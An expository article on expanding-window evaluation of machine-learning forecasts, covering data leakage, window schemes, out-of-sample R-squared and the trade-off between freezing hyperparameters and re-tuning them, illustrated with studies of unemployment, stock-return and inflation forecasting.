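# Expanding-window evaluation of machine-learning forecasts: re-estimating the weights while the specification stays fixed

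## How an expanding-window test works

An expanding-window test measures how accurately a model would have forecast in the past. A researcher with fifty years of monthly data trains the model on the first twenty years, forecasts the next month and compares the forecast with the outcome. The researcher then adds that month to the training data, retrains the model and forecasts the following month, repeating these steps until the data run out. Each forecast uses only data from its forecast origin (the date at which the researcher pretends to make it) or earlier. Economists often call this the recursive scheme. Machine-learning researchers call it time-series cross-validation, a term that also covers some closely related procedures.

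Training means estimating the model's weights, the numbers it learns from data, such as the coefficients of a regression or the connection strengths in a neural network. The specification is the set of choices made before training, such as which predictors to use, how many layers the network has, and how strongly to penalise large weights. With flexible models, researchers commonly choose the specification once, on early data, and then re-estimate only the weights as the window grows.

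### Why the score comes from later data

A close fit to the training data is weak evidence that a model can forecast. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) predicts US unemployment from 130 monthly series. With so many predictors and only a few hundred months of data, even a linear regression can overfit, matching accidents of the sample that will not recur. In a well-known case from finance, Goyal and Welch collected variables, such as valuation ratios and interest rates, that published studies had used to predict the stock market's return above the safe interest rate. The typical study reported a good fit within its own sample. Goyal and Welch found that, out of sample, none of the variables would have helped an investor do better than by using the average of past returns as the forecast, and most would have done harm.

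Standard cross-validation, which trains a model on a random subset of the observations and scores it on the rest, is not a fair test of forecasts on monthly economic data. Adjacent months are similar, so a model trained on March and May already has much of the information in April. The training set would also include events that came after the month being tested, so a model could be trained on a financial crisis and then scored on its forecasts for the year before it.

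How much keeping the time order matters depends on the series. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared the two approaches on 62 real series and three artificial ones, judging each by how well it estimated a model's error on unseen data. Cross-validation worked acceptably for stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. For series that did change, methods that kept the time order gave the most accurate estimates. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, object that the models in that comparison had no way to adjust to changing series, which makes the result hard to interpret. They defend random splits for models that predict a stationary series only from its own past values and leave no pattern in their errors. For changing series, which most questions about the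 economy involve, they too recommend keeping the time order.

### The procedure

Let $h$ be the number of months between a forecast and its target (the horizon), $R$ the last month of the initial window, and $N$ the last month of data. Let $x_s$ be the predictors observed in month $s$ and $y_{s+h}$ the outcome $h$ months later.

1. Set the forecast origin $T$ equal to $R$.
2. Estimate the weights on months 1 to $T$.
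3. Put the latest predictors, $x_T$, into the trained model to obtain a forecast of $y_{T+h}$.
4. Compare the forecast with the outcome and record the loss, a number that scores the error, such as its square.
5. Move $T$ forward by one month and return to step 2. Stop after the origin $N-h$, because later forecasts have no outcome to meet.

Step 2 hides a trap. A training pair consists of predictors and the outcome that followed them, and at origin $T$ the last pair with a known outcome has its predictors in month $T-h$. The weights therefore solve

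$$\hat\theta_T=\arg\min_\theta \sum_{s=1}^{T-h} L\big(y_{s+h},\, f(x_s;\theta)\big)+\text{penalty},$$

where $f$ is the model and $L$ the loss. A program that lines up every predictor with its future outcome first, and cuts the table at month $T$ afterwards, trains on $h$ outcomes that nobody yet knew. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes the same fault in recurrent neural networks, which take in short sequences of past values: if the programmer builds the overlapping sequences before dividing the data, future values end up in the training set.

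The rule also applies to data processing before training. Researchers usually rescale each predictor by its mean and standard deviation, fill gaps with estimated values (imputation), and often condense many predictors into a few common factors. These steps all estimate something from data, so the researcher has to repeat them at every origin using only months 1 to $T$. An average inflation rate computed over fifty years, for example, includes the last ten, so a forecast made in year forty that used it would draw on future data. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025), a study of fault detection in machine bearings, lists scaling and imputation over the whole dataset among the common flaws. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents leakage-checking software for biomedical data, similarly warns about any feature that draws on future observations.

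Hewamalage and colleagues used a simulated random walk to measure the effect of leaking future data into training. Each value in a random walk equals the previous one plus noise, so the best possible forecast repeats the last value. The researchers split the series into slow and fast components and forecast each separately, from 50 origins and 20 steps ahead each time. When they repeated the split at every origin, using only training data, the root mean squared error was 5.65, compared with 3.46 for repeating the last value. When they split the whole series once at the start, the error fell to 3.12. The method appeared to beat the theoretically best forecast because the slow components had carried information about the series' future into the training data.

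In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) forecast the monthly exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars. They first trained each model on 95 of their 113 months, then forecast the remaining 18 one month ahead, re-estimating each model every month. Every predictor of month $t$, including the moving averages, uses data only up to month $t-1$. The longest look-back is twelve months, so the first twelve observations cannot serve as training outcomes and the first fit has 83 training pairs.

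### Weights, hyperparameters and research design

Three layers of choice enter such a test, and they draw on the data in different ways.

The lowest layer consists of the many weights, which an algorithm re-estimates at every forecast origin. Chi and colleagues start each month's estimation from the previous month's weights to save computing time, making 500 passes through the data for the first fit and 100 for each later one.

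Hyperparameters are settings that training does not change. In the network of Chi and colleagues, they include the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the strength of the penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Chi and colleagues cannot choose the penalty by its fit to the training data, because that fit is always closest with no penalty. They therefore run the expanding-window procedure for each candidate setting over the validation period, the 1980s and 1990s, and keep the setting with the lowest total loss. In the test period, from 2000 onwards, they hold that setting fixed and re-estimate only the weights. They note that the validation losses are not a fair measure of accuracy, because they chose the setting for its low loss in those same months.

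The widest layer is the research design: the target, the predictors, the type of model, the loss, the benchmark, the list of candidate settings, and the dates at which validation and testing begin. Researchers usually make these decisions with the full history available to them, and the procedure does not check what they knew at the time.

### Expanding, rolling and fixed windows

The expanding window is one of three schemes that West and McCracken (1995) compare in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*. A rolling window has constant length, so each new month replaces the oldest one. Under the fixed scheme, the researcher estimates the weights once, on the initial window, and uses them for every later forecast. With an initial window of 240 months, the one-month-ahead forecast for month 242 uses weights estimated on months 1–241 under the expanding scheme, months 2–241 under the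 rolling scheme, and months 1–240 under the fixed scheme.

| Scheme | At origin 240 | At origin 420 | At origin 599 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | months 1–240 | months 1–420 | months 1–599 |
| Rolling | months 1–240 | months 181–420 | months 360–599 |
| Fixed | months 1–240 | months 1–240 | months 1–240 |

The fixed scheme differs from a fixed specification. Under the fixed scheme, the weights stop changing, but West and McCracken point out that new observations still enter as inputs. For example, the forecast for month 500 uses the predictors from month 499 and the weights estimated at month 240. With a fixed specification on an expanding window, the hyperparameters and the choice of predictors stay the same while the weights are re-estimated.

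Studies often mix these schemes. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) defines all three over blocks of time, with one estimation per block. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a study of company investment, starts each test year with a new five-year window, which grows from 20 to 24 quarters during the year. The window therefore rolls from one year to the next and expands within each year.

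### The average loss and out-of-sample R-squared

At the end of the procedure the researcher has one loss per forecast. Their mean is the test's headline number:

$$\bar L=\frac{1}{P-h+1}\sum_{T=R}^{N-h} L\big(y_{T+h},\,\hat y_{T+h}\big),\qquad P=N-R.$$

The forecast count $P-h+1$ follows Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*. A longer horizon leaves fewer forecasts, because the last few would have targets beyond month $N$. A larger initial window $R$ gives the early forecasts better-estimated weights but leaves fewer forecasts to average. The choice of $R$ also determines which historical periods the test covers. Judging whether a gap between two average losses exceeds what chance would produce requires a significance test.

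An average squared error of 0.04 means little by itself, so researchers compare it with the error of a simple benchmark. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define the out-of-sample R-squared as

$$R^2_{OS}=1-\frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar r_t)^2},$$

where $r_t$ is the return in month $t$, $\hat r_t$ the model's forecast, and $\bar r_t$ the average of all returns up to month $t-1$. A positive value means that the model's average squared error was lower than that of the historical average. Perfect forecasts score 1, and there is no lower limit. Campbell and Thompson began testing in 1927 or twenty years after a predictor's first observation, whichever came later, and let the benchmark use returns back to 1871, on the ground that an investor would really have had that longer record. Of four valuation ratios, two scored above zero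 when they placed no restrictions on the regressions.

The benchmark must be a forecast that someone could have made at the time, and not every "out-of-sample R-squared" meets that condition. *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* uses the name for a ratio whose denominator takes each company's mean over the four test quarters, which is known only after the year ends. No constant forecast for the year can have a smaller squared error than that mean, so the score is harsher than one measured against a constant set in advance. The paper discloses this choice and describes the metric as variance explained within the test window. Suppose a model's squared errors sum to 171, those of the historical average to 180, and those around the test-period mean to 168. The same forecasts then score 0.05 against the historical average and −0.018 against the test-period mean.

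### An example with 600 months

In an invented example, a researcher has 600 months of data, starts with a window of 240 months, and wants to choose a network's penalty strength from 20 candidates. Months 241 to 420 are the validation period, and months 421 to 600 are the test period.

The 360 one-month-ahead forecasts run from origin 240 to origin 599, with half in the validation period and half in the test period. The first fit has 239 training pairs and the last has 598. Validation requires 20 candidates × 180 origins, or 3,600 fits. The researcher compares the 20 average losses, keeps the best penalty, and makes 180 further fits for the test. The first test fit uses months 1 to 420, so the validation months now help to estimate the weights. The forecast for month 421 gives the first test loss, and only then does the researcher add that month to the training data for the forecast of month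 422.

There are fewer twelve-month forecasts, 349 in all, from origin 240 (target month 252) to origin 588 (target month 600). The first fit uses 228 pairs, because predictors from month 229 onwards have outcomes after month 240.

With the longer horizon, some test forecasts may also be made before validation ends. If the researcher assigns forecasts to periods by target date, the first test forecast is for month 421 and is made at origin 409, but the penalty depends on losses up to month 420. The eleven test forecasts from origins 409 to 419 would therefore use a penalty that nobody could have chosen at the time. Starting the test at origin 420 removes them and leaves 169 forecasts. Chi and colleagues describe their periods by target date, which would allow this overlap for their twelve-month forecasts, but the sum in their formula for test accuracy begins $h$ months after validation ends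 and so excludes the overlapping forecasts.

For one-month forecasts, the data reach the three layers of choice as follows.

| Data | Weights | Hyperparameters | Research design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–240 | in every fit | train every candidate | open to the researcher |
| Months 241–420 | in each fit from the month they arrive | their losses pick the winner | open to the researcher |
| Months 421–600 | in each fit from the month they arrive, after scoring | no contact | no contact, provided the researcher planned everything by month 420 |

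Software can enforce the choices in the first two columns. The last entry in the third column depends on the researcher, who in most studies is working after month 600 and has lived through some of the test months.

The test simulates forecasting on data that already exist, whereas a forecaster at month 420 would have had to commit to a number before the outcome was known. The data are also cleaner than what the forecaster would have had, because statistical agencies revise figures such as GDP after first publishing them and release different series at different times. Clark and McCracken note that a forecaster faces a different version, or vintage, of the data at each date, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out both revisions and release dates.

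## The case for choosing the specification once and re-estimating only the weights

Supporters of keeping the specification fixed throughout the test period mainly argue that the test months then have no influence on the settings. They add that a fixed specification is easy to declare in advance, puts rival models on equal terms, and needs less computing than choosing the hyperparameters again as data arrive (re-tuning).

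### Keeping selection out of the test period

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe a researcher who picks a model on validation data, sees a lower accuracy than expected on the test data, adds a penalty and tries again. The second test score will probably be higher, but it is no longer an unbiased estimate, because the test data influenced the choice of model. Hofman and colleagues also watched six doctoral students work through a prediction problem and asked what they would do about a disappointing test result. Half described steps that would have used the test data again.

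In *KellyBoost*, Li (2026) trains models that turn market data directly into portfolio weights. Li chose hyperparameters and predictors on data from 2003 to 2012, froze them, and measured performance on the untouched period from 2013 to July 2026, retraining every 21 trading days on an expanding window. Searching 7,871 candidate predictors, instead of using an earlier version's hand-built set of 174, roughly doubled every method's score on the selection data. In the test period, average growth per 20-day decision rose from 0.38% to 0.82% for a method that first forecasts returns and then optimises the portfolio, but fell from 0.67% to 0.56% for one neural network and from 0.49% to 0.20% for another. If Li had reported the selection scores as performance, the search would have looked successful for all three methods.

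Re-tuning does not have to spoil a test. If the settings are re-tuned at each forecast origin using only data available by then, every month is scored before it can influence any setting. But freezing the specification is simpler to check, because a reader only needs to verify that no setting changed after one date. With re-tuning, the reader has to verify that the code applies the right cut-off at every origin.

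Freezing the specification also protects only against selecting it by its test results. Knowledge of the test period can still influence the design. *Data-Driven Duration Management* (2026), a study of interest-rate forecasts, tunes on 2005 to 2014 and reserves December 2014 to February 2025 for testing. Its stated reason for choosing those validation years is that their mix of rising, falling and stable rates resembles the mix in the test period. That choice required looking at the test data, even though no algorithm was tuned on them.

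### Declaring the design in advance

Hofman and colleagues propose that researchers register a predictive study in two steps. Before any training, they record the target, the predictors, the data split, the success metric and the benchmarks. Before testing, they record the method, the hyperparameters, the random seeds, and whether anyone has already looked at the test data. A frozen specification is easy to register in the second step because it is a short list of values. A researcher who plans to re-tune would have to register the whole re-tuning rule: the candidates, the validation months at each date and how to handle ties.

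*Conformal Kelly* (2026), a study of investment strategies, tested two configurations on a sealed window of 683 trading days, from January 2022 to September 2024. Its registration allowed one run with no re-tuning afterwards, and required the results of both configurations to be reported, whatever they were. It also ruled out splitting the window to report a favourable part. That last rule matters for long economic tests, because a researcher can often find a decade in which the preferred model did well.

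A declaration that the specification was fixed in advance is only as credible as the evidence for its date. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) froze its first protocol on 13 October 2026, before fitting any forecasting model. It froze a second on 18 October, after 44 dated amendments, many of which responded to results on development data. Its script opened the test data once, on 20 October, and produced all the forecasts before reading any outcome. The study published hashes of the files, short fingerprints that change if anyone edits the contents. As stated in the paper, a hash cannot show when a file was frozen, and the study used neither a public registry nor a third-party timestamp.

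### Equal terms for rival models

Hofman and colleagues warn that researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the benchmarks, which inflates the apparent gain. Searching once on the same early data for every model, and then fixing each specification, limits this problem. Li gave every learned method the same candidate predictors, selection data and test procedure, and the proposed method, KellyBoost, did not have the highest growth. It grew by 0.47% per decision, against 0.82% for the method that forecasts first, although the uncertainty intervals were too wide to separate any two methods. The conditions were still not quite equal, because KellyBoost had 60 minutes of search and each rival had 45, and the neural networks drew their predictors from a pool that Li had ranked with KellyBoost.

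An identical search can also favour some kinds of model over others. In *Information Flow and Market Risk*, Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) forecast the volatility (how much prices fluctuate) of eleven US stocks. They searched for hyperparameters once, on the first 252 usable trading days, and then retrained each model before each of five long test blocks. Apple's test blocks begin in June 2002, so the settings chosen from about one year of data were used for the next two decades. For the longest horizon, 22 trading days, the first training set inside the search contained only 41 observations, and the search for boosted trees compared 108 configurations.

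The simplest competing forecast, which repeats the last available volatility, has no hyperparameters, so such a short search could not hurt it. It had the lowest average loss at all three horizons. At the one-day horizon, the boosted trees' average loss was almost 200 times as large. Lis and colleagues ran no re-tuned version, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the trees' poor performance came from the early search and how much from trees being unsuited to this target. They write that the results evaluate "this frozen-selection procedure, not a continuously re-tuned forecasting system".

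### Chi and colleagues: forecasting the risk of unemployment

The case for fixing the specification is stronger when there are plenty of early data and few settings to choose. Chi and colleagues describe their study of US unemployment this way. Their 130 monthly predictors start in February 1960, which gives 240 months of data at the first forecast origin, January 1980. The validation forecasts cover the 239 months from February 1980 to December 1999, and the test period begins in 2000.

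The paper's description of the data ends the sample in January 2024, but its account of the sample split ends it in December 2024. That account also mentions a twelve-month forecast made in December 2023 for December 2024, which requires the later date. The test therefore covers either 289 or 300 monthly forecasts, a difference too small to change how one reads the results.

Chi and colleagues forecast the change in the unemployment rate one month ahead. In place of a single number, they forecast seven quantiles of the possible outcomes. The 95% quantile, for instance, is the value that the change should stay below 95% of the time, so it describes the risk of a sharp rise. To train a model for the quantile $\tau$, they use the pinball loss

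$$L_\tau(y,q)=\tau\max(y-q,0)+(1-\tau)\max(q-y,0),$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $q$ the forecast. With $\tau=0.95$, an outcome 0.2 points above the forecast costs 0.19, and an outcome 0.2 points below it costs 0.01. The model can lower its average loss only by placing the forecast where outcomes exceed it about one time in twenty.

At each origin $T$ the weights minimise the sum of these losses plus a penalty:

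$$\hat\theta^{(T)}=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{s=1}^{T-h}L_\tau\big(y_{s+h},f_\psi(x_s;\theta)\big)+\lambda\Big(\sum_i\|W^{(i)}\|^2+\|\gamma\|^2\Big).$$

Here $\psi$ is the architecture of the network $f$, $W^{(i)}$ holds the weights of hidden layer $i$, and $\gamma$ holds those of the output layer. The double bars denote the sum of the squared weights. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $\lambda$ stays fixed while the sum of losses grows, the penalty has less effect as the sample lengthens.

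### The grid and the complexity index

Chi and colleagues search over networks with zero, one or two hidden layers and two, four or eight units per layer. The activation function, which lets a unit respond non-linearly, has three versions, one of which makes the whole network linear. They try each architecture with 40 penalty strengths between 0.2 and 10. They repeat the search for eight losses (one for each of the seven quantiles, plus squared error), so each quantile can end up with a different frozen specification.

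They put the total at about 11,520 jobs, which assumes four activation functions. They list only three, which gives 8,640. Many of these jobs are duplicates, because a network without hidden layers is a linear regression and has no units or activation function to choose. Removing the duplicates leaves 760 distinct settings for each quantile.

To make so many settings comparable, Chi and colleagues reduce each one to a single number, the complexity index. They train the model on the initial window, to January 1980, and compute the variance of its fitted forecasts over that window. The index divides this by the variance of the forecasts from a model with no penalty:

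$$r(\psi,\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_0(\psi,\lambda)}{\mathrm{Var}_0^{\max}}.$$

A model with $r=0$ makes the same forecast every month. With so many predictors, a model near $r=1$ can fit the training data almost perfectly, including its chance patterns. For each level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the researchers pick the combination of architecture and penalty whose index is closest to that level, then choose among these eleven combinations by validation loss. They report that searching all combinations gives very similar results.

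Chi and colleagues argue that this kind of selection has a limited risk of overfitting because there are few hyperparameters relative to the sample size. The largest network in the grid has 1,129 weights, while complexity is chosen from eleven levels using 239 forecasts. The argument is weaker for the extreme quantiles. Only about twelve of the 239 months should fall above a correct 95% forecast, and errors in those months count 19 times as much as errors in the rest, so a few bad months can determine which level is selected.

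### Warm starting and the cost of re-estimation

Chi and colleagues begin each fit from the previous month's weights, which is called warm starting. With 500 passes for the first fit and 100 for each later one, the 539 forecasts from February 1980 to December 2024 take 54,300 passes per setting. Starting fresh each month, with 500 passes per fit, would take 269,500.

Every fit uses all the months available by then and counts old and new observations equally, so in that respect the procedure is full re-estimation. Whether it reaches the same weights as training from scratch depends on the model. A linear quantile regression with this penalty has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any starting point if it runs long enough. A network with hidden layers can have many solutions, and which one training reaches depends on where it started. The weights for December 2024 could then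 still reflect the path that training took from 1980.

*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) reports that a network trained first on half the data and then, from those weights, on all of it did worse on new data than a network trained from scratch on the full dataset, although both fitted the training data equally well. This concern is milder for Chi and colleagues, since each month adds less than half a percent to the training data and their networks are small and penalised. They argue that the gradual growth of the window helps to maintain forecast quality, and they found that different random seeds changed the results little. They do not report a comparison with networks trained from scratch, which would directly test whether warm-starting harms their forecasts.

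The most practical argument for fixing the specification is that it saves computation. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) compares estimating hyperparameters and weights once for the whole test with estimating both again every day, and describes the first as computationally lighter. Re-estimating only the weights lies between these extremes. In Li's study, repeating the specification search for all five learned methods before each of the 163 decisions would occupy 30 processor cores for about four weeks.

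Freezing the specification saves Chi and colleagues less computation than it appears to. Every candidate has already made 24,300 passes by the end of validation. Keeping all of them running through the test period would add 30,000 passes each, and they could then choose the candidate with the lowest loss so far at every origin. Monthly re-tuning would therefore take a little more than twice as much computation as freezing. The researchers had the four graphics processors from the original search, so computation alone does not explain the choice to freeze.

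### What the frozen settings earned after 1999

Chi and colleagues compare each model with a benchmark that ignores the predictors and forecasts the historical quantile, recomputed every month. The table below shows how far the model's average loss fell below the benchmark's, with both losses divided by $\tau(1-\tau)$ to put the quantiles on a similar scale. Standard errors are in brackets. The last column shows the largest test gain among the eleven levels, which could be identified only in hindsight.

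| Quantile | Level chosen on validation | Gain on validation | Gain on test | Best level on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.47 (7.35) | 0.10 (0.09) | 4.50 at 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 4.76 (3.42) | 0.24 (2.89) | 0.24 at 0.1 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 3.58 (2.69) | 0.99 (1.83) | 0.99 at 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 3.43 (2.68) | 2.52 (2.08) | 3.16 at 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 10.68 (3.88) | 7.26 (5.59) | 8.17 at 0.4 |
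| 90% | 0.3 | 17.41 (6.30) | 19.94 (10.71) | 19.94 at 0.3 |
| 95% | 0.1 | 21.44 (7.56) | 16.59 (7.76) | 27.46 at 0.2 |

The model's gain over the benchmark was smaller on test than on validation at every quantile except the 90%. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher picks the best of several candidates. At the four lower quantiles, including the median, the test gains are close to zero or within about one standard error of it. The model kept most of its advantage at the upper quantiles. At the 95% quantile, it cut the benchmark's loss by about 20% on validation (from 107.81) and 17% on test (from 95.59). Only the 90% and 95% quantiles have test gains above 1.65 standard errors, the threshold for the darkest shading in the paper's table.

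The standard error at the 5% quantile is oddly small in the test period, at 0.09 compared with 7.35 on validation. With a standard error this small, the model's loss can hardly have differed from the benchmark's in any test month. Chi and colleagues do not comment on this.

At the 95% quantile, level 0.1 gained 21.44 on validation and level 0.2 gained 21.13, a difference too small to distinguish them given standard errors of 7.56 and 11.34. The frozen specification kept 0.1, which did worse on the test, gaining 16.59 while 0.2 gained 27.46 (with a standard error of 12.30). The broader choice to use a penalty held up much better, since models without one lost to the benchmark at all seven quantiles in both periods. A researcher who learned from the 1980s and 1990s that these models need strong shrinkage would have been right for the next two decades.

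When Chi and colleagues ran the same exercise with linear activation only, the linear model did about as well as the network and its forecasts were nearly identical. With the level again chosen by validation, the test gains for the linear model and the full network are 7.66 and 7.26 at the 75% quantile, 17.13 and 19.94 at the 90%, and 26.98 and 16.59 at the 95%. The differences at the 75% and 90% quantiles are small compared with the standard errors. The gap of about 10 points at the 95% quantile is larger than the network's standard error of 7.76, but it disappears at level 0.2, which validation chose for the linear model and where the network would have gained 27.46. Charts for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production show the same similarity. The freedom to choose a non-linear architecture therefore helped little here, so a test on this problem gives little evidence about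 whether freezing would suit a model whose architecture matters more.

The conclusion about complexity also depends on which models the grid contained. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo, 2026) uses a standard US dataset of the same kind and examines four series, including unemployment. As a linear model gains parameters, its forecast error rises sharply near the point where it can fit every training observation exactly, then falls again and settles. The models beyond that point all fit the training data perfectly and would score close to 1 on the complexity index, yet their forecast accuracy differs. Chi and colleagues assume that models with similar complexity forecast about equally well, and they checked this only within their own grid. Carriero and colleagues attribute the gains to implicit regularisation that extra parameters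 can create, and they do not recommend adding parameters for its own sake. Their finding does show that a frozen specification is limited by the list of models it was chosen from.

### Limits of the evidence

Chi and colleagues expect a small gap between validation and test if the set of hyperparameters is not too large and the data contain no major structural change. Their study, with its eleven levels, meets the first condition reasonably well. The second is harder to judge, because the test period includes the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. After the pandemic began, the forecasts trained on squared error became erratic, while those trained on the pinball loss stayed plausible. Chi and colleagues explain that squaring gives extreme observations far more influence. Monthly re-estimation could not correct the erratic forecasts, because the loss is part of the specification,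 which stays fixed.

The study uses revised figures for both selection and testing, so the selected penalty may be too weak for noisier first releases. The researchers report that they normalised all the data, but not whether the averages and standard deviations came only from months before each forecast.

Above all, the study has no re-tuned version to compare with the frozen one. The last column of the table roughly shows how much a different frozen level could have gained: 10.87 at the 95% quantile, 4.40 at the 5%, and less than one point at each of the others. Re-tuning could not have identified the best level in advance, but it could have changed the level partway through the test. Month-by-month losses for all eleven levels would show whether the evidence for 0.2 over 0.1 built up early enough to be useful.

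## The case for choosing the hyperparameters again as data accumulate

The case for re-tuning rests on what a real forecaster would do, since the test is meant to imitate one. A forecaster who chose a penalty strength in 1999 would be unlikely to keep it until 2024 regardless of how the forecasts performed, and would at some point tune the model again on the accumulated data. To measure how accurate that forecaster would have been, a researcher has to score the whole procedure, including the tuning. A test with frozen settings measures only how well one early choice holds up.

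Re-tuning, like re-estimation, must use only data from the forecast origin or earlier. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, criticise a common shortcut that breaks this rule. The researcher runs every candidate setting through the full history and picks the one with the lowest average error. The weights behind each forecast are estimated only on past data, but the setting depends on errors that had not yet been observed when the forecast was made.

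### How researchers re-tune

Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2019), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, forecast five US series, including unemployment and inflation, from January 1980 to December 2017. They train every model on an expanding window and choose the hyperparameters again every two years. They chose this interval partly to save computing time. They also argue that two more years of data would hardly change the best settings, because the new observations make up only 2–3% of the enlarged training set. That figure is too low for their own data, which start in January 1960. The latest 24 months made up about 9% of the sample in 1982 and still 3.6% in 2016, so the argument is reasonable for the later decades but weaker for the 1980s.

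Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, predict the returns of almost 30,000 US stocks and measure accuracy from 1987 to 2016. They re-estimate and re-tune once a year. For the 1987 forecasts, they train on 1957–1974 and choose the hyperparameters on 1975–1986. Each year after that, the training sample grows by one year and the twelve-year validation sample moves forward by one year. For 2016, the training years are 1957–2003 and the validation years are 2004–2015. One drawback is that the weights come from the training years alone, so the twelve most recent years influence the forecasts only through tuning.

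Gu and colleagues also leave part of the specification frozen. They considered a full search over neural-network architectures unrealistic, so they fixed five in advance, with one to five hidden layers, and reported results for all five. They still use the validation years to decide when to stop training, so the networks combine the frozen and re-tuned designs.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues kept neural networks out of their main comparison for a related reason. Choosing an architecture again at each date was impractical, and fixing one in advance might have favoured the models they could re-tune. In the stock study, the networks did well despite having fixed architectures. The best, with three hidden layers, had an out-of-sample R-squared of 0.40% per month, measured against a forecast of zero. Random forests, which average many decision trees, reached 0.33%, and boosted trees, which add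 up small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, reached 0.34%.

Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026), in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, re-tune less often. They forecast daily yields on US government bonds from 1977 to 2024 and divide the period into blocks to allow for structural shifts in the economy. In each block, they choose the hyperparameters on the first training window and keep them until the block ends, but re-estimate the weights every five business days. The training windows of the first block end between February 1981 and February 1986, so one set of hyperparameters lasts about five years. Even with new hyperparameters for each block, the machine-learning models were less accurate overall than repeating the last yield or using ARIMA, a classical model that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors, with one block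 as the exception.

Chen and colleagues re-tune most often. They forecast UK inflation 1 to 24 months ahead with boosted trees, using summaries of the price changes that government statisticians record in shops. At every forecast origin, they compare 49 candidate settings by average absolute error over the latest 48 months with known outcomes. They tune the main competing model, which uses only past inflation, the same way. This tuning reacts slowly at long horizons, because the newest 24-month forecast they can score was made two years earlier, and the oldest of the 48 almost six years earlier.

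| Study | Weights estimated again | Hyperparameters chosen again | Data that decide the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues | at each origin, expanding window | every two years | all past data, or the latest quarter of them |
| Gu and colleagues | every year, expanding window | every year, except network architecture | the latest twelve years |
| Singh and colleagues | every five business days, expanding or rolling window | once per block | the block's first training window |
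| Chen and colleagues | every month, rolling window of 120 months | every month | errors over the latest 48 months |

### The computing cost

Chen and colleagues re-tune monthly without a new round of validation for each choice. They keep every candidate running through the whole test, as Chi and colleagues could also have done. They store each candidate's forecasts and, once the outcomes arrive, its errors. They then choose a setting by comparing averages of the stored errors, which requires no further training.

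In the earlier example of 600 months, validation covers months 241–420 and testing covers months 421–600. With 100 candidates instead of 20, the frozen design needs 100 × 180 fits for validation and 180 for the test, or 18,180 in total. Fitting every candidate for all 360 months and storing the forecasts takes 36,000 fits, about twice as many. Repeating the 180 validation forecasts from scratch for every candidate before each test month would take more than 3.2 million.

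The method works only if a candidate's forecasts do not depend on which candidate won earlier. Starting each candidate from its own previous weights, as Chi and colleagues do, meets this condition, but starting each month's training from the previous winner's weights does not.

The validation method can affect the amount of computation more than the decision to re-tune does. Under the scheme of Gu and colleagues, each candidate needs one fit per year, because a single set of weights produces all of its validation forecasts. Over the 15 test years of the example, that would take 1,500 fits, less than one-twelfth as many as the frozen design needs with monthly re-estimation. However, the forecasts would come from older weights that are updated less often.

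### Why the best penalty can change with the sample size

Re-tuning may be necessary even if the economy never changes, because the best penalty can depend on the number of observations. The type of penalty and the way the researcher writes the loss determine whether it does.

Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on the squared coefficients, shows this most clearly. Suppose there is one predictor $x$, scaled so that its mean square is 1, and the outcome is $y=\beta x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ months of data, ridge regression chooses

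$$\hat b=\arg\min_b\sum_{s=1}^{n}(y_s-bx_s)^2+\lambda b^2=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\hat b_{0},$$

where $\hat b_0$ is the estimate without a penalty. The penalty therefore multiplies that estimate by a shrinkage factor $c=n/(n+\lambda)$, which lies between 0 and 1. If true coefficients of this kind average zero and have variance $v$, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$E(\hat b-\beta)^2=c^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-c)^2\,v.$$

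The first term is the noise that remains in the estimate, and the second is the error from shrinking a true effect. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$c^*=\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2/v},\qquad\text{so}\qquad\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{v}.$$

The best penalty $\lambda$ is the ratio of the noise variance to the coefficient variance, which does not depend on $n$. The same $\lambda$ therefore remains best as data accumulate, even though it shrinks the estimate less and less.

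The result changes if the researcher divides the sum of squared errors by $n$ but not the penalty. A penalty $\tilde\lambda$ on this averaged loss is equivalent to $\lambda=n\tilde\lambda$ on the summed loss, so the best $\tilde\lambda$ is $\sigma^2/(nv)$, which falls as $n$ grows. A researcher who keeps $\tilde\lambda$ fixed continues to shrink the coefficients as strongly as when the sample was small.

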